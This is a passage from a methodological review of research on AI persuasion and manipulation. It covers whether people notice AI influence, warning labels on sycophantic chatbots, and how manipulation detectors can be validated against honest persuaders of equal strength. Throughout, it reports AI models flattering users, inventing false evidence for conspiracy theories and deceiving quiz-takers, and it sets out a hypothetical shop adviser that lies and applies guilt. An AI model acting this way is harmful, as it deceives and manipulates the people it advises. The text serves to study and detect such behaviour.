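Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came closer to this by measuring each person's opinion three times. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of reviews or four actual reviews, and again after seeing the other source. The researchers counted the change in rating after each source as that source's influence. Finally, participants ranked the sources by helpfulness.

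People ranked the more influential source higher in about two thirds of cases. In 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people ranked them above the reviews (27–28% against 15.6%).

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the summary was the stronger influence in 28% of all cases, and people ranked the reviews higher despite this in 28% of all cases, then people never ranked the summary higher when it had influenced them more. The 28% more likely covers only the cases that people misjudged. If so, the summary could have been the stronger influence in up to 39% of cases, and people would have underrated it even more.

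Helpfulness also differs from influence, since someone may call a summary unhelpful because it misled her. The order of the sources creates another problem. Suppose someone reads a negative summary, which lowers her rating from 4 to 2, and then negative reviews, which leave it at 2. By the researchers' measure, the summary had all the influence. But if the reviews alone would also have lowered her rating to 2, she has good reason to say that her opinion rests on them. In this experiment, summaries had much more influence when people read them first. The comparison of rankings with influence was also exploratory, so it provides only moderate evidence that people underrate AI summaries.

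### Noticing that the AI has moved

In a debate, the AI may change its position more than the person does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started out on the opposite side. A control group read a static statement instead. The 266 participants' opinions barely moved compared with the control group's, but GPT-4o moved a long way towards the position of the person it was debating.

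Participants then rated how similar the AI's position had been to their own at the start and at the end. They used a nine-point scale, while the researchers measured the actual gap on a five-point scale, so the raw numbers are not directly comparable. Two steps on the participants' scale roughly equal one step on the researchers' scale.

| Chatbot | Measured closing of the gap | Perceived closing of the gap |
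|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.77 of 4 steps (44%) | 2.32 of 8 steps (29%) |
| Personalised | 1.91 of 4 steps (48%) | 2.92 of 8 steps (36%) |

By this conversion, people noticed between two thirds and three quarters of the movement. Most of the movement was by the AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether people notice changes in their own opinions. It is more relevant to flattery, since someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot has given in may treat its agreement as independent support.

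People can also overestimate how much they have changed. In the Italian study with four weekly conversations, many participants reported a fairly large change of opinion even though their conviction stayed much the same. So researchers can't correct self-reports by assuming that everyone understates the influence.

### Noticing an effect without resisting it

The best evidence that people can sense an effect comes from an experiment on investment advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and several rankings were defensible. Participants then talked to GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and ranked the companies again.

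For a random half of participants, the AI connected its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income or values. It used the same facts and argued for its assigned ranking in the same order for everyone. The researchers also varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality, but this had no clear effect on decisions.

| Outcome | General arguments | Arguments tied to the person's life |
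|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influence, from 1 to 7 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

The group that the AI influenced more also felt more influenced. Less experienced investors also reported more influence than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29). They moved further towards the AI's ranking too, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Participants may have inferred the influence rather than noticed it as it happened. They had written down a ranking, talked to the AI and submitted a new ranking only minutes later, so anyone who remembered making a change could infer that the AI had probably caused it. This inference is useful but requires a clear memory of one's earlier view. The driver may not have had one, because she never wrote down which tablet she preferred before she opened the chat.

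Participants rated the AI's influence only after they had submitted their final ranking, so the ratings also can't show whether noticing the influence earlier would have helped them resist it. To test that, researchers have to make people aware that the AI may influence them before or during the conversation.

### Warning people in advance

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warning labels with 2,610 participants. Each participant talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict from their own life. The AI had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The banner above the chat was either blank or carried one of three messages: that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that it might do this and that such agreement harms relationships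 and wellbeing.

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Outcome | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morality | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right (95% confidence interval) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
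| Willingness to repair the relationship (95% confidence interval) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The researchers describe this as a gap between how people see the AI and how much it influences them, but the results support a weaker claim. The labels' effects on perceived objectivity (−0.11) and on feeling in the right (−0.09) were almost the same size, although only the first was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The intervals for feeling in the right extend beyond that threshold, so a small protective effect remains possible.

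Even so, the label's effect would be small compared with the harm. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people felt 1.03 points more in the right after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to a critical one. If such ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the stronger label lowered them by 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.14 points, or by 0.30 points at the limit of the interval. These reductions are between an eighth and a third of the 1.03-point gap. The comparison is rough because everyone in the label experiment talked to the sycophantic AI, so the experiment did not measure how much influence there was to remove.

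A general warning may fail because it doesn't tell people which statements to distrust. Someone who believes she treated her sister fairly will think the AI is right to agree with her, and assume the warning is meant for people who are in the wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues mention the third-person effect as a possible reason. They also suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that the labels did not reduce.

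More specific knowledge can reduce an AI's influence. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which pointed out tactics in individual messages, greatly reduced movement towards the AI's goal. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. They also rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, so perceived and actual influence fell together in that study. People warned about political bias have a reason to doubt the AI's arguments against their views, whereas people warned about flattery have to doubt a compliment.

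### Recognising false claims

People need to recognise a false claim before they can report that an AI deceived them. In the experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues fact-checked the persuaders' claims and asked participants how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this feeling and the share of claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

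Measurement error can't explain much of why the observed correlation is only about 0.05. If the share of inaccurate claims has a reliability of 0.7 and the single question about lying has a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.05 / √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.08. Some participants may have thought that a persuader was mistaken rather than lying, but the phrase "made things up" should have covered many invented facts.

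People sometimes don't know which way an AI is pushing them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants often misread the AI's position, and 19.3% of responses moved away from the position it actually took. Someone who has misread the AI's position can't reliably say whether it persuaded them.

### Whether the person's own verdict should count

If manipulation is wrong because of how it treats a person, it seems odd to decide whether it happened without asking her. Her view can also change what counts as acceptable. Someone who asks a fitness coach to shame her into running has agreed to the shaming, unlike someone who asked only for a training plan, though the coach's words might be identical in both transcripts. A person's objection can reveal a failed attempt at manipulation, which would not show up in sales figures.

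The trouble is that people can object only to what they notice, and some kinds of manipulation work only if they go unnoticed. Suppose a manipulative adviser talks to 1,000 customers and changes the decisions of 200. Of those 200, only 10% realise that something was wrong, because the others still believe what it told them. Of the 800 whose decisions it did not change, 40% saw through it. The number of customers who report manipulation is then

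0.10 × 200 + 0.40 × 800 = 20 + 320 = 340

About 94% of the reports of manipulation come from people whom the adviser failed to influence. Across customers, reporting manipulation and being influenced by it correlate at −0.25. A detector that agreed closely with these reports would mostly find failed manipulation.

The invented percentages fit deception better than pressure. A customer who believes a lie has no reason to report it, but one who gives in to nagging or guilt usually knows that the adviser pressured her. Self-reports should therefore be a better criterion for testing a detector of guilt appeals than for testing a detector of false claims.

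It is partly for the driver to decide whether the adviser's remark about her children was acceptable, and an experiment can't prove her wrong about that. But she can be as wrong about whether it changed her order as the shoppers were about the stockings, because that is a question of cause and effect. A developer who uses self-reports as a criterion should therefore claim that the detector predicts what people object to, not what influences them.

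### Endorsement after disclosure

A possible compromise is to tell people everything and then ask them to judge. The researcher would tell the driver about the shop's instructions and correct the adviser's lies. The driver could then keep or cancel her order, and say separately whether she minded how the adviser had treated her. This respects her judgement without relying on her to detect the lies. She also doesn't need to know what caused her decision, only whether she still wants the tablet.

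The disclosure may itself change her answer. She may cancel because she is angry with the shop, because she feels foolish, or because she thinks the researcher expects her to. The sponsored-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives some evidence of this. The table compares the share of people whom the promotion steered with the fall in the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 once they knew which books were sponsored. The share steered is estimated as the excess over the 20% expected by chance.

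| Condition | Steered to a sponsored book | Fall in the share who kept their book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 2.4% | 1.2 points |
| AI shows sponsored books first | 6.8% | 3.2 points |
| AI told to persuade | 41.2% | 5.2 points |

If only people who had been steered gave up their books, the fall should be roughly proportional to the number of people steered. The persuasive AI steered six times as many people as the AI that only showed sponsored books first, but the fall was 1.6 times as large.

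About 35% of participants had kept their book instead of taking the money. If steered participants did so at the same rate, those who had been steered and had kept their book made up 6.8% × 0.35 = 2.4% of the group whose AI only showed sponsored books first. The share keeping a book fell by more than that, 3.2 points, so some people probably gave up a book they would have chosen anyway, perhaps because they disliked learning that it was sponsored. This is only suggestive, because the 95% confidence interval for the fall (1.4 to 5.1 points) includes 2.4.

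With the persuasive AI, the steered participants who had kept their book made up about 14% of the group, and the fall of 5.2 points is little more than a third of that. The rest may have endorsed their choice or been reluctant to admit a mistake. Keeping a sponsored book was also reasonable, since sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

Researchers could measure the effect of the disclosure by adding a group that never talks to the adviser and only reads accurate information about both tablets. Suppose 45% of this group choose tablet A, compared with 65% of the adviser's customers. If the customers' share falls to 50% after disclosure, the disclosure has removed 15 of the 20 percentage points the adviser added. If it falls to 35%, it is 10 points below the comparison group's share, and at least those 10 points reflect a reaction to the shop's behaviour or to the researcher.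 This comparison measures group effects but can't show why any particular customer cancelled.

The timing of the question also matters. If the researcher asks the driver before she takes a tablet, her answer can't depend on whether it made her groggy. Disclosure can correct false beliefs, but it can't undo a change in what someone wants, such as the stronger wish for AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found among users of warm chatbots.

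### Complaints and ratings as labels for a detector

A company with millions of users already has complaints and ratings, and may be tempted to train or test a manipulation detector on them. Complaints can contain information missing from the transcript. For example, a detector can't tell from the conversation whether a discount really ended at midnight, but a customer can find out by checking the price the next morning. Complaints also show which remarks people object to, and these may differ from the ones the developer anticipated.

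The absence of a complaint is a poor label for judging a detector's accuracy. Of the 1,000 customers in the example above, 660 reported nothing. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 conversations, since the adviser was manipulative in every one. If the company counted the 660 unreported conversations as harmless, it would calculate that only 34% of the flags were correct. It might then adjust the detector to ignore the conversations in which the deception worked.

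Comparing complaint rates between versions of an adviser has a similar weakness, because a company that keeps the version with fewer complaints could end up with one that lies skilfully. A version that clumsily pressures people with deadlines may draw many more complaints, even though it sells little.

Satisfaction ratings contain even less information about influence. In the investment experiment, Rahman and colleagues also asked participants to rate the AI's response quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, performance and moral trustworthiness, and their willingness to use it again. Tying arguments to participants' lives raised the share who changed their ranking by 24 percentage points, but didn't detectably change any of these seven ratings. For six of them, an exploratory analysis suggested that any difference was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The studies of sycophancy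 and hidden incentives also found that users often give good ratings to advisers that serve them badly.

Asking users which tactics an AI used does not solve the problem. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI was told to use one strategy, giving facts about what a donation achieves. Participants nevertheless rated it above the professional canvassers on all seven tactics in the questionnaire. Its lead was larger for helping people plan their donation (15.0 points) and for leading them through increasingly firm commitments (12.6) than for giving facts (10.3). The AI may have used some of the other tactics, but the researchers suspect that the ratings partly reflect a general feeling of being convinced. A detector trained on such answers could learn to flag any persuasive conversation, including an honest one.

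A company can get better labels by questioning a random sample of users instead of waiting for complaints. A few days later, it could ask them whether anything the adviser said had turned out to be false, whether they had felt pressured, and which message was responsible. Users need less insight to answer questions about specific events than to judge whether they were influenced, and a random sample includes people who would never have complained. The company could then tell half of the sample what instructions the adviser had followed before asking everyone whether they objected. Comparing the two halves would let it estimate how many objections were missing only because users did not know what had happened.

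## Comparing manipulation with honest persuasion of equal strength

Suppose the shop questions a random sample of customers and finds that those who talked to its manipulative adviser regret their orders more often than those who only chatted about football. The regret may come from the manipulation or from the tablet itself, because the adviser sold more of tablet A, which leaves 30% of its users groggy. An honest adviser that sold as much might have caused as much regret. To separate these explanations, researchers need an equal-strength comparison, in which a non-manipulative persuader argues for the same tablet and changes preferences by the same amount.

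### What each comparison measures

In the hypothetical tablet study, the manipulative adviser raised the average preference for tablet A by 13 points, and a neutral conversation raised it by 4. The table adds invented figures for four other comparison conditions.

| Comparison condition | Average change | Adviser's lead | What the lead measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | +2 | 11 | Everything about talking to the adviser, including the novelty of chatting with an AI |
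| Neutral conversation | +4 | 9 | The persuasive content, honest and manipulative together |
| Static information about both tablets | +7 | 6 | What the adviser adds to reading |
| AI with the same goal but no instruction to manipulate | +10 | 3 | What the instruction to manipulate adds, by whatever route |
| Honest persuader of equal strength | +13 | 0 | Nothing about preferences, but differences in other outcomes reflect how the adviser persuaded |

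The same adviser can therefore have a correctly measured effect of 11 points or 3 points, depending on the comparison. Readers need to know which comparison a study used before judging whether its effect is large. They also need to know what the static information contained, because the one-sided cards that Akbulut and colleagues used make the AI's advantage look smaller than a balanced leaflet would.

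An AI adviser with the same goal but no instruction to manipulate is the right comparison for testing whether that instruction makes an adviser more persuasive. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because the uninstructed adviser may still manipulate people, and the instruction may also make the other adviser livelier or more forceful. If the instructed adviser's customers know less or regret more, the cause may simply be that it persuaded more of them.

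Researchers can use an equal-strength comparison to study manipulation's other effects on people, but not to test whether it persuades them more than honest persuasion does, because the two shift preferences equally by design.

### When a detector tracks only persuasive strength

Suppose a company tests two detectors on four advisers. One detector responds to manipulation and the other to persuasive strength, perhaps because it flags any long, confident message.

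| Adviser | Effect on preference | Flags from the strength detector | Flags from the manipulation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and weak | 5 points | 20% of messages | 10% of messages |
| Manipulative and strong | 12 points | 60% | 60% |
| Honest and strong | 12 points | 60% | 10% |
| Manipulative and weak | 5 points | 20% | 60% |

If the company had tested only the weak honest adviser and the strong manipulative one, both detectors would have flagged the manipulative adviser more often, and both would have looked valid. Including the strong honest adviser shows the difference between them, because only the strength detector flags it as often as the strong manipulative one. A developer who used the strength detector to improve a product would therefore remove good arguments.

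Real detectors may have this fault. In Shen and colleagues' study of everyday advice, the only score that correlated with changes in belief was a general rating of how persuasive the AI was.

### What can still differ at equal strength

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest adviser and a manipulative one each talk to 100 customers, half of whom start work early. Each adviser gets 24 customers who would have chosen tablet B to choose tablet A instead.

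| Outcome | Honest adviser | Manipulative adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Customers moved to tablet A | 24 | 24 |
| Of all 100, how many know the risk of grogginess | 80 | 45 |
| Of the 24, how many start work early | 4 | 12 |
| Of the 24, how many still prefer tablet A after a month | 14 | 9 |
| Of the 24, how many keep their order after full disclosure | 21 | 13 |

The manipulative adviser's customers know less about the risk because the adviser told them that the critical reviewers had a grudge. If it had only made them feel guilty, this difference might not have appeared.

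The two advisers are equally persuasive on average, but the manipulative one leads three times as many early starters into a bad choice. The honest adviser mentions the grogginess, so it mostly persuades people with free mornings, whom tablet A suits. A guilt appeal or a false deadline works regardless of when someone gets up. If 30% of early starters would choose tablet A anyway, the honest adviser raises that share to 38% and the manipulative one raises it to 54%. About 150 early starters per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

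The effects of manipulation could last longer than those of honest persuasion or fade sooner, since a customer may drop a choice she made in a hurry but keep one based on a lie she still believes. Disclosure should affect the two groups differently, because the honest adviser's customers already know that the shop wants to sell tablet A, while the manipulative adviser's customers learn both this and that the adviser lied to them.

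### Making two persuaders equally strong

Researchers can match the two advisers in strength by strengthening the honest one or weakening the manipulative one. The obvious things to adjust are message length, the amount of information and the number of turns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues showed how much the first two can matter. In one of their experiments, they made an AI write about as briefly and slowly as elite debaters.

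| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect relative to the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Speed-limited AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |

The speed-limited AI only tied the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

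The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

The share collected is the fraction of the planned sample that has already taken part. If the desired average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

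This made the average message length similar, but the speed-limited AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. The limit also changed how people saw the AI. They rated its arguments and their own learning about 12 points lower than with the unrestricted version, felt about 7 points less understood, and found it 7.5 points more like a human. If an outcome such as regret depends on warmth, slowing an AI down could change that outcome as well as the AI's persuasive strength. The AI's instructions were to inform people, so the experiment demonstrates a way to match persuaders but doesn't test manipulation.

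For a detector study, it is better to settle these adjustments in a pilot, so that every participant in the main experiment meets the same version:

1. Measure the manipulative adviser's effect and the effects of several honest versions with different amounts of information. Suppose the manipulative adviser gives 15 facts and raises preferences by 12 points, while honest versions with 5, 15 and 30 facts raise them by 6, 10 and 13.
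2. Estimate which honest version would match. Here, a straight line between the last two suggests about 25 facts.
3. Randomly assign new participants to the two matched advisers and a neutral conversation.
4. Check that the effects are equal within a margin set in advance.

The check is necessary because pilot estimates contain error. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.8 before and after, 450 people per group leave a standard error of 1 point on each effect. With 100 people per group in the main experiment, a gap of 4 points could easily go undetected, so a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the advisers are equally persuasive. Researchers can instead require the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −2 and 2 points. If the advisers are equally persuasive, about 960 people per group give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement.

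Matching two advisers on persuasive strength usually means they differ in some other way. In this example, the honest adviser needs 25 facts to be as persuasive as the manipulative one is with 15, so its customers may know more simply because it told them more. Adding a second honest group whose adviser uses only 15 facts would address this. If the manipulative adviser's customers know less than both honest groups, neither the extra facts nor a difference in strength can explain the result.

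### Why researchers shouldn't select people by how much they changed

If the study skips the pilot and one adviser is more persuasive than the other, comparing only people who changed by the same amount undoes the random assignment. Suppose half of each group is stubborn and half is easily persuaded. Stubborn people keep 80% of any change for a month and easily persuaded people keep 40%, whichever adviser they talked to.

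| | Manipulative adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Change among easily persuaded people | 20 points | 10 points |
| Change among stubborn people | 10 points | 0 points |
| Who changed by exactly 10 points | Stubborn people | Easily persuaded people |
| Share of that change left after a month | 80% | 40% |

The type of adviser makes no difference to how long a change lasts. But a researcher who compares only the people who changed by 10 points will conclude that changes caused by manipulation last twice as long. The selected groups contain different kinds of people, because it takes a stronger push to move a stubborn person by 10 points.

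Random error adds a further bias. Suppose the honest adviser moves people by 6 points on average and the manipulative one by 12, and only a third of the variation in change scores is real, as in the earlier example of a noisy rating. The researcher selects people whose ratings rose by 12. In the manipulative group, their real change averages 12 points. In the honest group, it averages only

6 + 0.33 × (12 − 6) = 8 points

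because many of them reached 12 partly by chance. At follow-up, the honest adviser's effect will seem to have shrunk by a third even if nothing has faded. Adding the immediate change to a regression as a control variable causes the same problems. Researchers therefore have to equalise the advisers before the experiment, and analyse everyone they assigned.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

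Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to comparing persuasion of equal strength without aiming to. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers admitted only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or against it. In all but the third experiment, both AIs were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the first three experiments, with the share of the AI's checkable claims that a fact-checking model rated false.

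| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

With safeguards removed, the two effects differed in size by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), so any difference in the AIs' strength was probably no more than about 4 points. But arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

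The AIs in the fourth experiment also affected what people were willing to say in public, more so when they argued against a theory than when they argued for it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each moved beliefs by 16 to 25 points in either direction. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Across all four models, arguing against a theory lowered the proportion of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points with any model, and that increase was not quite significant.

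After the conversation, a second AI corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief among people who had heard arguments for the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, both groups received a correction, which reversed the effect of arguing for the theories but preserved the effect of arguing against them. We would expect this if people abandon beliefs that rest on lies and keep the rest. However, the correcting AI was also persuasive, because belief wouldn't have ended below its starting level if the correction had only removed the effect of the lies.

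The two AIs also argued for opposite conclusions, and the fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false, so the differences could come from the truth of the conclusion rather than the methods of persuasion. Demand effects also don't cancel out when the AIs argue opposite sides.

The column for arguments against the theories avoids this problem because both models argue for the same conclusion. The model without safeguards made about three times as many false claims as the model told to be accurate (11.8% against 4.0%), yet the two reduced belief by similar amounts (12.1 and 11.0 points). This is the closest these experiments come to comparing a dishonest and an honest persuader of equal strength. But the researchers recruited the two samples separately. People in these groups also gave no later rating, so it is unknown whether the two reductions lasted equally well.

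### Truthful and deceptive persuasion in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, sometimes cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) had the same AI argue for both true and false answers. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

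| Condition | Chose the answer Claude argued for | Answered correctly | Difference from people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

Compared with people alone, deception had a slightly larger effect than truthful persuasion, but the gap of 2.9 points is well within the margin of error (a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 10). The first column's percentage is almost twice as high for truthful persuasion, but most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. When Claude argued for the right answer, the share of people who chose its answer (88.6%) should also be almost the same as the share who answered correctly (82.4%), and it isn't. If the higher figure is correct, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by about 18 points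 and had the larger effect.

Whether two persuaders are equally strong also depends on whether their effects are measured in points or as a share of the possible change. People alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, so truthful persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deception could lower it by up to 70.2. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points, or 41% of the possible gain, and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1 points, or 22% of the possible loss. Researchers need to choose the scale before they match persuaders, or start with people near the middle, as Costello and colleagues did.

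The effect of deception faded during the quiz. The share of people who followed Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or roughly 14 points from the first question to the last. For right answers, the decline was 0.45 points per question and not significant. When people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude.

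This suggests that a detector should be tested over repeated conversations, where a deceptive adviser may lose influence that an honest one keeps. But every participant dealt with an AI that was sometimes truthful and sometimes deceptive. Someone who caught it lying may also have doubted its true claims, so the quiz can't show how well a consistently honest adviser would have done. A better experiment would give each person an adviser that was always honest or always deceptive.

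### Deliberative polls as a standard

Most political opinions can't be checked against a right answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions before and after they read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

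In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six AI models, either about topics covering 65 policy proposals or about travel. The models had no instruction to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in an earlier deliberative poll. The two changes were positively associated, both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such association, so the policy discussions seem to have caused it.

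On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after people talked to an AI (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that AI models tell people what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, although they didn't test this.

The direction of a change in opinion is weak evidence of how it came about. If a well-informed panel would favour tablet A, an adviser that lies in favour of tablet A also moves people towards the panel's view. The experiment had no manipulative AI, so it can't show whether manipulation would weaken the association. Researchers could test this by adding two AIs that argue for the same side of each proposal, one honest and one manipulative, and matching their average effects. Because both would then move average opinion in the same direction by the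 same amount, researchers would have to compare the results with the polls on other measures, such as who changed their mind or whether the parties moved closer together.

### If honest persuasion is weaker

An honest persuader may be unable to match a manipulative one, because the manipulator can use every true argument and also lie. The equal-strength comparison would then describe a situation that never occurs in practice. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) supports this worry with an experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations from GPT-3.

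In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the AI to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by more than half when it argued for false theories, partly because it then often declined to promote them. The instruction made no detectable difference when the AI argued against them. Researchers can therefore bring honest and manipulative advisers closer in strength by choosing topics on which both sides have good arguments, such as the choice between two tablets with different drawbacks. If the honest adviser is still less persuasive, they can weaken the manipulative one, although the results then apply only to the weakened version.

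Sometimes no honest argument should succeed. For example, an adviser that tells the truth about grogginess may never persuade a bus driver on early shifts to take tablet A. Researchers can then estimate how far the information alone should have persuaded her. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) made this estimate for a persuasion game. Human persuaders succeeded with 34% of human targets, but a program that chose rationally from the same information would have been persuaded only 2% of the time. Not all of this gap reflects irrational influence, because in about 20% of all cases the person and the program made different choices that were equally good given the information. The method requires knowing what each option is worth to the person, which is feasible in a game but hard for an opinion on immigration.

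### If honest arguments still mislead

An AI told to be honest may still choose its facts selectively or get them wrong. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still increased belief in conspiracy theories, although few of its claims were false. Across the first three experiments, the AIs promoting the theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. They did this partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which the researchers call paltering. A fact-checker that examines one claim at a time would pass most of these conversations.

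Researchers should therefore check the whole conversation as well as the individual claims. They can require the honest adviser to state its goal and mention the strongest point against its own side. They can also have raters look for important omissions and test what customers believe afterwards. If customers come away thinking that tablet A has no side effects, the adviser wasn't honest enough, even if every sentence was accurate.

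The "honest" adviser will still be somewhat selective, which usually makes the comparison understate the harm of manipulation, because it compares misleading people a little with misleading them a lot. A clear difference would therefore still be convincing, but finding no difference would be hard to interpret because the two advisers may have been too similar.

### If strength is part of the harm

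Manipulation may harm people because it makes an adviser more persuasive, and equalising the effects hides that part of the harm. Suppose the manipulative adviser in the earlier example had moved 30 of every 100 customers to tablet A before the researchers weakened it to match the honest adviser's 24. Of those 30 customers, 15 start work early.

| Adviser | Customers moved to tablet A | Early starters among them |
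|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, full strength | 30 | 15 |
| Manipulative, weakened | 24 | 12 |
| Honest | 24 | 4 |

The full-strength manipulative adviser leads 11 more early starters into a bad choice than the honest adviser does. Eight of those 11 remain when the two advisers are equally persuasive, and the other 3 come from the manipulative adviser's extra persuasive strength. A study that included only the two matched advisers would underestimate the total harm. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the full-strength adviser as a third group and comparing all three with a neutral conversation. The shop can use the full-strength group to measure how many customers the adviser harms. The matched groups are for testing whether a detector responds to manipulation or merely to a persuasive adviser.
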